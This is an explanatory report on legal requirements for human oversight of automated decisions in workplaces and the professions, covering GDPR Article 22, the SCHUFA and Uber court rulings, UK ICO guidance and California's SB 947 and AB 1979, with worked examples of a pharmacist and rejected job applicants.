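# Mandatory human oversight of automated decisions in workplaces and the professions

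## What a legal requirement for human oversight asks for

Mandatory human oversight means a rule that a person must review, approve or answer for something a computer has produced, whether a decision about somebody or a piece of professional work. Lawmakers, courts and professional bodies have written such rules for areas such as dismissals, court filings and prescriptions, and the rules differ widely. One might require a manager to review a software score before an employee is dismissed because of it, while another holds an individual pharmacist, rather than the employer, responsible for a wrong dose. Both are called human oversight, so readers learn little from hearing that a country "requires human oversight of AI" unless they also know the details of the rule.

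### The software, and how common it is

An automated decision system is software that produces a score, ranking, recommendation or decision about a person, which somebody uses to assist or replace human judgement. California uses a very similar definition in Senate Bill (SB) 947, its 2026 law on dismissal and discipline at work. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, reproduces the text. The definition excludes spam filters, firewalls, calculators and databases, but plain statistical modelling is enough for a tool to qualify. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) lists attendance analytics, productivity scores and customer-rating systems among the tools that could qualify.

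Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. Estimates of how common it is depend heavily on who is asked and what they are asked. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six of its mostly wealthy member countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm had adopted at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and in Japan it was 40%. A firm counted as an adopter if it used software for any one of 15 purposes, which ranged from allocating work schedules to tracking location and sanctioning poor performance. The OECD attributes its high totals to this broad definition. Tools that sanction poor performance matter most for a law on dismissals, and their adoption rate across all six countries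 was only 14%.

Workers report lower figures. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed 70,316 people across the EU by telephone in late 2024 and early 2025. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) includes the questionnaire. Asked whether their rosters or shift hours were "automatically allocated to you via a device" such as a computer or phone, 24% of workers said yes. For work tasks, the figure was 21% (Joint Research Centre, *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU*, 2025). The question closest to discipline was whether a low rating or score could automatically cancel or suspend a worker's shifts. The Joint Research Centre describes everything other than the allocation of shifts and tasks as much less frequent.

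Two other European figures are easy to misread. Desmarais (2025), writing for Euronews about a study for the Commission, reports that a quarter of Europe's workplaces automate decisions that managers traditionally took. This is a share of workplaces, with large and small ones counted equally. ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of 'algorithmic management' systems* reports that 42% of EU workers are subject to algorithmic management, a share expected to reach 55.5% within five years, but does not give the question that produced the 42%. The Joint Research Centre also reports 42%, for workers under mild forms of both digital monitoring and algorithmic management, but the match may well be a coincidence.

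### Where the person stands

Human oversight covers the arrangements by which people monitor an automated system, correct or override its output, or stop it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add that the overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to act. They also judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The laws discussed below are less demanding and mostly require only that a person took part or could have done so.

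Human oversight can take three forms. In the most familiar, often called "human in the loop", a person approves each decision before it takes effect, as when a manager must sign every dismissal. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while someone watches and steps in if something looks wrong. A "human in command" sets the system's aims and limits and reviews its results in bulk. For example, a hospital safety officer might review a month of output, find that the error rate has risen and order retraining.

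Having a person approve every decision is probably the safest way to catch a single glaring mistake, but the approver sees only one case at a time. If a scoring tool marks down older workers by a few points each, no single file will look odd, and only somebody who compares hundreds of them can find the pattern. Gaube and colleagues make this point about fairness between groups. They argue for combining several layers of oversight, with one for single outputs and another for the system's behaviour over time. Most legal requirements specify one layer and leave the rest to the organisation.

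### Five forms of requirement

The legal forms differ in whom they bind and in what a person has to do wrong to break them.

| Form | Who must comply | When the person acts | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on solely automated decisions | The organisation that decides | Before the decision takes effect | Deciding with no person taking a meaningful part |
| Right to human review on request | The organisation that decided | Afterwards, if the affected person asks | Refusing the review, or only going through the motions |
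| Oversight designed into the system | The developer, and then the organisation that uses the system | While the system runs, using controls built in beforehand | Supplying a system that nobody can follow or stop, or running it with no competent person in charge |
| Duty to verify and answer for the work | The individual professional | Before signing or releasing the work | Failing to check it properly |
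| Reserved task | Anyone without the licence, and any organisation that hands the task to software | During the task, which the licensed person performs | Letting software or an unlicensed person do it, even if the result is right |

In the table's top row, "meaningful" human involvement means review by someone with the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result. Approving the output without examining it is rubber-stamping, and a rule that accepts a signature as proof of involvement will allow a good deal of it.

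Small changes of wording can move a bill from one form to another. California's Assembly Bill (AB) 1979, on AI in health care, began near the top of the table. Its April 2026 version, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), required hospitals and clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of decision-support software, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgement when approving a decision based on that output. The signed text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces, requires "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise that judgement. A hospital can therefore comply even on a day when no professional exercises it. This makes the provision closer to designed-in oversight, but with the duty on the hospital instead of a developer. The law also contains a reserved-task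 rule, which bars AI from independently performing any clinical function legally reserved for licensed people.

### One pharmacist, two decisions

In a hypothetical case set in autumn 2027, when both of these new laws will be in effect, a California hospital uses software to score its pharmacists on how many medication orders they clear per hour. The software flags one pharmacist for dismissal, but she is slow because she phones doctors about doses that look wrong. The same afternoon, another program drafts a prescription for a blood thinner, a doctor signs it, and it goes to her to check.

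The ban on solely automated decisions applies to the dismissal. Under SB 947 the hospital may not rely on the flag alone, and if it relies primarily on the flag, a person must corroborate it by checking the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files. A conscientious manager might open the log, confirm that the pharmacist cleared fewer orders than her colleagues, and sign. The score is accurate and the hospital has probably complied with the law, but nobody has asked whether orders per hour is a sensible measure of a pharmacist. A less conscientious manager may simply accept the flag, since people tend to go along with a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong (automation bias). Software sets shifts and workloads for many more workers than it sanctions, but the ban covers only discipline and dismissal, so it would not apply if software set hers. Her union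 may also have bargained the protection away, because SB 947 lets a collective agreement waive it if the agreement provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

A right to human review on request would let her demand a second decision. In California, if the hospital relied primarily on the software, she gets a written notice, a person to contact and, if she asks, a description of her own data, but nobody has to reconsider the decision. The European Parliament has asked for more for EU workers, including a right to request a review when they believe a decision has infringed their rights. Even a strong right to review would help her only after she had lost her job, and only if she was willing to challenge the decision.

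If the hospital were in Europe, the EU AI Act would require its software to be designed so that people can oversee it. The Act treats software for managing workers as high-risk, a category with special duties, and divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. This could help every pharmacist whom the software scores, including those who never complain, but it does little for one whose manager could have overridden the software and chose not to. As the OECD points out, many algorithmic management tools do not use AI, and those fall outside the Act.

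The two professional forms do not help her here. Dismissing an employee doesn't require a licence, so the task isn't reserved for licensed professionals, and a manager doesn't answer to a licensing board for a careless review.

The position is nearly reversed for the prescription. SB 947 does not apply to clinical decisions, and AB 1979 no longer contains the clause that would have banned sole reliance on software. Review on request suits patients badly, because they seldom know there is anything to question and a wrong dose may harm them before any review. The hospital must still take those reasonable steps to keep her judgement free. A program that allowed her to accept a draft but not to reject it would look like a breach. It is much less clear whether a queue too long to read properly would also be one.

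In this case, the professional forms of the requirement are the patient's main protection. *Duties of a Pharmacist*, in the California Code of Regulations, allows only a pharmacist, or an intern under a pharmacist's supervision, to evaluate and interpret a prescription. AB 1979 stops the hospital from giving that check to software. These rules determine who checks the prescription but don't set a standard for the check, so the patient depends on the pharmacist's duty to verify. Failing to use her best professional judgement, or to consult the patient's records where the work calls for it, can count as unprofessional conduct under the section reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code*.

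The patient in the invented case has a fairly solid safeguard, but the pharmacist bears the consequences if it fails. Existing California law stops anyone who developed or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the text on CalMatters' legislative site, AB 2575, a 2026 bill, would also have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the software broke the chain of responsibility. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so the hospital and the software company can still try to blame the pharmacist.

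The two decisions also affect each other, because the score that marks her for dismissal penalises the telephone calls that her professional duty requires. None of the five forms addresses this, because each covers one decision at a time. AB 2575 would have addressed it, at least in its April 2026 version, which protected care workers from retaliation for using their own judgement, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The remaining protection is an older and vaguer statute, AB 1286 of 2023, which lists conduct that would subvert a pharmacist's exercise of professional judgement as a breach of pharmacy law, according to LegiScan's *California 2023 AB1286 Chaptered* (2023). A lawyer could argue that a crude productivity score is conduct of that kind, but the argument could easily fail.

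### Laws, future laws, proposals and standards

Of the rules in the pharmacist's case, only the pharmacy regulations are in force in early December 2026. AB 1979 and SB 947 have been enacted, but AB 1979 takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Hunton, *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots*, 2026), and SB 947 on July 1, 2027. No employer or hospital has yet had to obey either law, and no court has ruled on what "primarily" or "reasonable steps" means.

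The European Parliament's request is a proposal, passed by 451 votes to 45 with 153 abstentions. The European Commission had to reply within three months but could refuse if it gave reasons. AB 2575 was also a proposal, and it failed. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) counts five major health-related AI bills that reached Newsom in September 2026. He signed three and vetoed two, but he praised the aims of both vetoed bills and invited the legislature to try again.

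Professional standards are the rules of conduct and guidance issued by licensing, disciplinary and professional bodies, which can act without waiting for a legislature. They bind only the profession in question, and guidance may not strictly bind even that, although a disciplinary panel can use it to judge whether work was competent. Legislatures can also set rules of this kind by statute. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that, in the same week as SB 947, Newsom signed a law that bars lawyers from handing core work wholly to AI. Such a non-delegation rule lets professionals use AI as an aid but not hand over their professional judgement.

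Judging a trend requires all four kinds of evidence, weighted differently. A count of laws in force would miss both California statutes. A count of every bill would include vetoed ones and overstate what the successful ones achieved, because bills are narrowed before they pass. Newsom vetoed a broader predecessor of SB 947 in 2025, and the version he signed had lost its protections for gig workers and its requirement to warn employees in advance. Proposals are decent evidence of what unions, professions and legislators want, but they don't reliably predict what employers will have to do.

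Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont require psychotherapy to come from a qualified professional, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026). Utah, by contrast, expressly permits AI mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI.

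## Decisions made solely by machine, and what counts as human involvement

The ban on solely automated decisions is the oldest of the five forms. It began in France with Article 2 of the data protection act of January 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of somebody's behaviour on automated processing that profiled their personality. Public bodies and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. The word "sole" made this rule much weaker than the one for courts, and most later disputes have been about how much else has to go into a decision before the ban stops applying.

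The European Community adopted a version of the looser rule in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. Member states had to give people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, for example on their performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018 and kept the rule almost intact in Article 22.

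### Article 22 part by part

Article 22 covers a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for a person or "similarly significantly affects" them. Ending somebody's contract has legal effects. For similarly significant effects, the regulation's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. A video service's choice of what to recommend next usually falls short, according to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection in the UK. (ADM stands for automated decision-making.)

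The GDPR does not define "solely", but European data protection authorities have issued guidelines on its meaning. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the case law, summarises them: the human involvement must be more than symbolic, and it must come from somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may leave a decision entirely to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The EU Court of Justice has since held that national laws authorising automated decisions must provide the same minimum safeguards. Stricter conditions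 apply to sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnicity and trade union membership.

Article 22 therefore combines two of the five forms. It imposes a ban and, where an exception applies, gives a right to human review on request. According to the ICO, the standard of review is similar before and after the decision, but the later reviewer must also consider any new information the affected person supplies.

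Organisations have a reason to overstate their staff's role in automated decisions. Once a decision counts as partly human, the organisation no longer needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, and the article no longer gives the person affected a right to contest the result. That person may also lose the right to an explanation. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited the GDPR's right to information about a decision's logic to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises that reading because software can be crucial to a decision that a human formally takes. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which granted a request for this information in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated.

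### A credit score can be the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and supplies them to lenders and other businesses. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman called OQ in the court papers asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

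If that argument had succeeded, Article 22 would have done little for borrowers. SCHUFA could have said that it only calculated the score, and the bank could have said that it made the decision but did not know how the score was calculated. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) thought companies could use this gap to get round the ban. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), it held that the score is itself the decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Producing such a score is then unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can break even if nobody affected complains.

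The ruling rests on a finding by the German court that referred the case that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant had a poor score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for commentary on constitutional law, argues that without this finding it is less clear that a score is a decision. A bank whose staff regularly lend to people with poor scores might therefore fall outside the ruling. The judgment gives no percentage at which a bank's reliance on scores becomes strong.

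The CJEU asked how far the outcome followed from the score, not what the bank's employees did with the score, how long they spent on it or whether they had authority to ignore it. This test is harder to pass with paperwork, since a bank can write a manual that tells staff to use their judgement and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score. The reasoning could plausibly extend to a company that sells scores rating job applicants, if employers reject almost everybody below a certain mark. However, the case was about credit, and when an employer builds and runs its own tool, there is no similar gap between the company that scores and the company that decides.

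### What Uber's reviewers did

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether the people a company had included in its decision process played any real part in the decisions. On April 4, 2023, it gave three linked judgments on claims by a group of London drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud.

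Uber described a two-stage process, set out in the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then took the final step. Under internal protocols, they had to analyse other facts and circumstances before confirming or ruling out fraud. The team worked in Kraków, and Uber said it had investigated each case manually, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the ruling.

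On paper, Uber's procedure was respectable, with two people instructed to look beyond the software's signal. The lower court accepted Uber's account of human review in 2021. According to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023), the appeal court overturned that finding because Uber had not shown that the reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber did not explain how the reviewers had influenced the decisions about three of the drivers, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them respond. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

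The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed him personally before the deactivation, he did not dispute this, and the court found it sufficiently plausible that a human had intervened.

The court was stricter than the guidelines in making the company prove that its reviewers had influenced the decisions. But it was rather lenient about the proof, and does not seem to have looked much beyond the interviews. An interview shows that a person took part, but a reviewer can hold one with no intention of changing the outcome. A cynical company might conclude that it need only telephone each driver and keep a note of the call.

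The Ola case was mainly about access to information. In 2021 the lower court ordered Ola to explain the logic of a decision that the court classed as fully automated. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. On appeal, the drivers asked about the fraud probability score that Ola gave them, their "earning profile" and the way Ola allocated trips. According to WageIndicator's summary of the case, the appeal court held that Ola had wrongly refused to provide this information, and that its answer must be full enough for drivers to understand or challenge a decision. Ola and Uber both pleaded trade secrets, but the court held that these could not justify withholding everything.

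A newer Dutch case could extend Article 22 well beyond dismissals. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV and Uber Technologies Inc*, published on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, a foundation claims that Uber breaks the ban whenever its software sets a driver's pay for a trip or chooses which driver to offer the trip to. These are allegations, and it may be difficult to show that individually small decisions affect a driver significantly.

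### Two newer definitions

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, and its provisions on automated decisions took effect on February 5, 2026. The ICO's *Introduction* to its 2026 report on recruitment describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. A British organisation can now let software make a significant decision on almost any of the legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests, provided these outweigh the effect on the person. It must still tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data.

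The same Act put into statute something that the EU has left to guidelines and courts. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 turns this phrase into a list of what the person should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
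- have discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. A human must be involved before the organisation applies the decision to the person, and designing the system or entering the data doesn't count. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a human resources manager reviews the records before issuing a warning. In an example of a solely automated decision, an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift, and nobody reviews the result.

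The ICO's consultation on this guidance closed on May 29, 2026. The regulator plans to use the guidance in a statutory code of practice, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Until then, the five criteria are the regulator's opinion of what the Act means, and a court could disagree.

California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement in rules that bind businesses from January 1, 2027. These rules are separate from SB 947 and its corroboration requirement. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about jobs, pay, loans, housing, education and health care. A decision falls outside the rules only if a person knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. These conditions are close to the British list,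 but a business that fails to meet them faces milder consequences than under the GDPR. It has to give notice, explain its use of the technology to people who ask and, with several exceptions, let them opt out.

### Who rejected the other 490?

Suppose that a recruitment tool ranks 500 CVs, and a manager reads the top ten, invites some of those applicants to interview and rejects the other 490 with a click. The ICO considers a nearly identical case in its set of examples, *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, and concludes that the tool rejected the 490. The manager did not consider their applications, so there was no meaningful human involvement. The test applies separately to each candidate, so the same recruitment round can produce ten human decisions and 490 automated ones.

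Many employers seem to be in this position without realising it. During 2025 the ICO contacted 37 employers it thought were probably using automated recruitment tools. Most of them believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 were probably making solely automated ones. All 16 agreed to act on its recommendations. The exercise suggests that employers misjudge their own processes, but it can't show how common the practice is in Britain, because the employers were not a random sample and *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's report, describes the exercise as voluntary engagement and not an audit.

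The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the report, describes a tool that labelled candidates red, amber or green. The manager could open every candidate's answers and had been trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrated on the greens, looked at some of the ambers and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classed the red rejections as solely automated. The chapter also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and human resources professionals said they had automated rejections entirely.

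Managers have always stopped reading CVs once they had enough good candidates, and nobody thought the order of the paper pile had decided who was rejected. An employer could therefore object, with some justification, that leaving CVs unread doesn't mean the tool made the decision. But the order of a pile is mostly luck, whereas the tool has evaluated each applicant. If it marks people down for the wrong reason, they may meet the same fault at every employer that uses it.

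If an employer requires a particular qualification and its software rejects everybody who says they lack it, the ICO does not count this as automated decision-making, because a person set the rule in advance and the software only applies it. A pass mark on a "fit" score is different, even if a manager chose the mark, because the software still has to evaluate the person to produce the score. The distinction makes sense as a reading of the law, but it lets an employer avoid the rules on automated decisions by using a crude filter that excludes more good applicants than a careful score would.

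Reading all 500 CVs for two minutes each would take almost 17 hours. Many employers will prefer to accept that the tool decides and comply with the rules that follow. How far those rules protect rejected candidates depends largely on where they applied.

| Law | May the tool reject candidates by itself? | What a rejected candidate can get |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Only under one of the three exceptions | Human intervention, a chance to contest the result, and information about the logic |
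| UK GDPR since February 2026 | Yes, on almost any legal ground, with tighter limits for sensitive data | Human intervention, a chance to contest the result, and information about the decision |
| California's privacy rules from January 2027 | Yes, after notice | An explanation, but no opt-out if the tool only assesses ability to do the job, works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate |

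Like the patients in the pharmacist's case, rejected candidates may not know there is anything to question. *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, the ICO's older draft guidance, describes a company that receives 20,000 applications and uses software that is 99.9% accurate to remove those that miss the minimum criteria. The ICO expects the software to eliminate about 20 suitable people, which assumes that every error is a wrongful rejection. Those people can at least compare their CVs with the published criteria and complain, but a candidate a tool ranks 300th for "fit" has no such criteria to check and probably won't question the ranking.

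### The reviewer who always agrees

A reviewer may have the file, the training and the authority, and still approve every recommendation. None of the tests sets a minimum rate of disagreement, and adding one would be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it by overturning good decisions. The ICO's position in 2019 was that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Constant agreement is therefore a reason to look more closely, and there must then be records of what the reviewer did.

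An unbroken run of approvals is more suspicious the longer it is and the higher the system's error rate. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases and its errors are independent, a batch of 50 has a 60% chance of containing no errors, so a careful reviewer could easily approve all of them. A batch of 1,000 is likely to contain about ten errors, and the chance that it contains none is less than 1 in 20,000, so a reviewer who has approved all 1,000 has almost certainly missed something. An organisation can do this calculation only if it has measured the error rate some other way, for example by having someone decide a sample of cases without seeing the system's answer.

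Reviewers may also agree with an automated decision because disagreeing is risky for them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, collected cases of this kind in *TechDispatch #2/2025*. It lists a dozen false assumptions about human oversight, including that a decision stops being automated once a human supervises it, that the supervisor has real authority, and that oversight can make up for a defective system.

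From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had formal power to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review under targets that rewarded volume. Reports of insurers' doctors spending seconds on a claim suggest that human review can be similarly inadequate in medicine.

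The Polish advisers would pass a test based only on job descriptions, but would probably fail the British one, which requires a real ability to influence the outcome. A regulator could not establish this without knowing what local managers had told their staff, and an employer is unlikely to put that in its compliance file.

The EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation" for settings where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation would treat the system as if it operated alone and design its safeguards accordingly. The EDPS disclaims any legal interpretation in the paper, so the proposal is advice on good practice. It fits the two court rulings quite well, since the CJEU looked at how strongly lenders relied on the score and the Amsterdam court expected Uber to prove that its reviewers had made a difference.

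### The reviewer who sees only the score

The law is clearer about a manager whose screen shows only a name, a score of 34 out of 100 and two buttons. The manager may have full authority to press either button but has no grounds for disagreeing with the score. The ICO has told reviewers to consider all the available input data and to take additional factors into account. Its newer criteria require attention to the data behind the decision, and California's rules call for analysis of other relevant information. This manager meets none of these standards. In the EU, the test in SCHUFA is whether the decision draws strongly on the score. The result is much the same, because someone who has only a score can hardly avoid relying on it heavily.

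Adding an explanation to the screen gives the manager only limited help. A manager who reads "low score: short periods in previous jobs" learns what the system weighed, but not that the applicant had been on a series of fixed-term contracts. The EDPS warns that explanations of routine cases can make people overconfident in a system and leave them no better at recognising the unusual cases it handles badly. A later section covers experiments on reviewers that test how large this effect is. For the review to count legally as human involvement, the manager needs the CV or other evidence that did not come from the system, and enough time to read it.

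### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Article 22 would state when solely automated decisions are allowed, and the contract exception would become easier to use. At present, the fact that a person could make the decision just as effectively can count against a company's claim that automation was necessary for the contract. Under the proposal, that fact alone would no longer be enough to defeat the claim.

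The Commission says the package will simplify the rules and make European companies more competitive, and estimates that it could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It describes the change to Article 22 as a clarification that gives companies legal certainty and keeps the existing three grounds. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists a staff working document that the Commission published with the proposal, but the Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the new wording abandons a prohibition with limited exceptions.

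Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec tried to provide part of the missing assessment in a study for the European Trade Union Institute. They examined how four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or a successful claim, including those against Uber and Ola, would have gone under the amended law. They argue that in the deactivation case, Uber could have said that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even though its staff could have made the decisions. A second amendment would have made it harder for the drivers to get evidence, because a company could resist a request for personal data that a worker wanted for an employment dispute.

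The second finding seems more serious. Even with an easier contract exception, Uber would still have owed the drivers human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. The court found no evidence that Uber had let the three drivers give their side, so they might well have won anyway. But without access to their data, they might not have got far enough to make the argument. The study comes from an institute with a clear interest in the result, and no one can test how the case would have gone under a different law, but its reasoning is specific enough to check.

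The amendment to Article 22 may not survive. In February 2026 the presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, circulated its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft compromise under discussion in the Council dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The AI half of the Omnibus reached a provisional deal on May 7 and was adopted in July. The GDPR half was still before the European Parliament after that and remains a proposal.

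Some supporters of looser rules doubt that new wording alone would achieve much. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the data protection authorities that have read the GDPR broadly would read its new exemptions narrowly unless the EU also reformed enforcement.

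## Human review of firing, discipline and other decisions about workers

Article 22 of the GDPR protects workers because its general rule on automated decisions with legal effects also covers firing. In 2026 California, Italy and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted rules specifically for decisions about workers. These rules define more precisely than Article 22 which decisions must involve a person. They differ over what that person must do, and even more over what a worker gets if the employer breaks the rules.

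### From SB 7 to SB 947

California succeeded on its second attempt. Its first bill, SB 7, passed the legislature in 2025. It would have required employers to tell workers and job applicants before using an automated decision system on them, and would have banned the use of customer ratings as the only or main input. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025. In his veto message, quoted in an analysis for the Assembly's privacy committee, he accepted that unregulated systems could harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for firms using "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought customer ratings were a useful way to reward good employees, and wanted the legislature to address specific unfair uses of them.

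Newsom's objection to the notices had some merit, because the definition of an automated decision system is broad enough to include attendance analytics. Employees of a large firm might have received many notices about software that would never affect them. But advance notice is the only kind that reaches workers whose employer later denies that the software mattered.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote both bills, left the advance notices and the ban on ratings out of SB 947. Amendments then removed a good deal more from the bill between June 2026 and its signing on September 30.

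| | Version of June 16, 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Check required when the employer relies primarily on the software | An independent investigation by a human reviewer | Corroboration by a human, who may use the software's own input data |
| What a worker can ask for afterwards | A copy of 12 months of data, the software's output, the vendor's name and any impact assessments | A description of the worker's own data |
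| Predictions of workers' behaviour | Banned as a basis for employment decisions | No general ban |

A smaller change may matter to unions. As the committee described it, the June version barred employers from using software to predict *or* punish workers' exercise of their legal rights, while the signed law bars them from using it to "predict and take adverse action". The prediction alone seemed to breach the June wording, but an employer now seems free, at least under this law, to make one if it does not act against anyone because of it. The committee's analysis mentions one product that makes such predictions, Perceptryx, whose "Union Vulnerability Index" flags groups or locations where staff seem likely to organise.

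### What a Californian employer must do

From July 1, 2027, SB 947 bans employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, and requires a person to corroborate any such decision based "primarily" on its output. The statute's text, as reproduced by GovBuddy, lists evidence this person might use: managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. The interviews may include online customer reviews. An employer could therefore feed customer ratings into a score and then use customer reviews to confirm it.

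The reviewer may also rely on the same data that produced the output. As in the pharmacist's case, checking that data can catch a wrong record but miss a bad measurement. The committee's analysis describes a company whose AI cameras penalised its delivery drivers when other cars cut in front of them, which cost some drivers a bonus. If a similar system recommended a warning, a manager who checked the event log would find the event there, correctly dated, and could take that as support for the warning. To learn what happened, the manager would have to watch the footage or ask the driver, and the law does not require either.

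If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it for the decision. "Misleading" may be the strongest word in the law, because a score can be arithmetically correct and still misrepresent someone's work. But the reviewer acts for the employer, which may not welcome that conclusion. Employment in California is also generally at will, so an employer that has to discard a score can still dismiss the person for any other lawful reason, or for none.

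An employer that relied primarily on the software must give the employee a written notice along with the decision. The notice must be a separate document, in plain language, stating that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the software's output. This requirement is useful because a company that skipped the review must either omit the notice, which is a breach, or put a false statement in writing.

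### The worker who is never told

The statute does not define "primarily", and National Law Review expects litigation over it. The definition matters because an employer that treats a productivity score as one factor among several owes the employee no corroboration, notice or description of the data, so the employee may never learn that there was a score.

The legislature tried to help workers by shifting the burden of proof. Once somebody has shown that an employer used an automated decision system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the law. This helps workers in a dispute, but a worker who doesn't know about the software can't start one. The clause applies when an employer used the system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the rest of the law concerns discipline and termination. "Deactivation" appears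 to be left over from the version that covered gig workers. An employer's lawyer might argue that the burden does not shift for an ordinary dismissal, but the same sentence also mentions termination, so a court would probably reject the argument.

California's separate privacy rules, which SB 947 leaves in place, will fill part of this gap by requiring many businesses to give notice, but they may also not cover employers who treat the score as one factor in a decision.

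The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. The commissioner can investigate, issue citations and order temporary relief while a case continues. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so an employer that unlawfully dismissed 200 people would owe $100,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation. Prosecutors can also seek injunctions and punitive damages, which may worry a large company more than the civil penalty.

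Employees cannot sue for their own losses under the law. They may be able to use California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets workers pursue civil penalties on the state's behalf. A National Law Review article that takes the employees' side treats this route as available but notes that it does not provide lost wages or compensation for distress. A worker might therefore prove that a dismissal was unlawful without recovering any lost pay.

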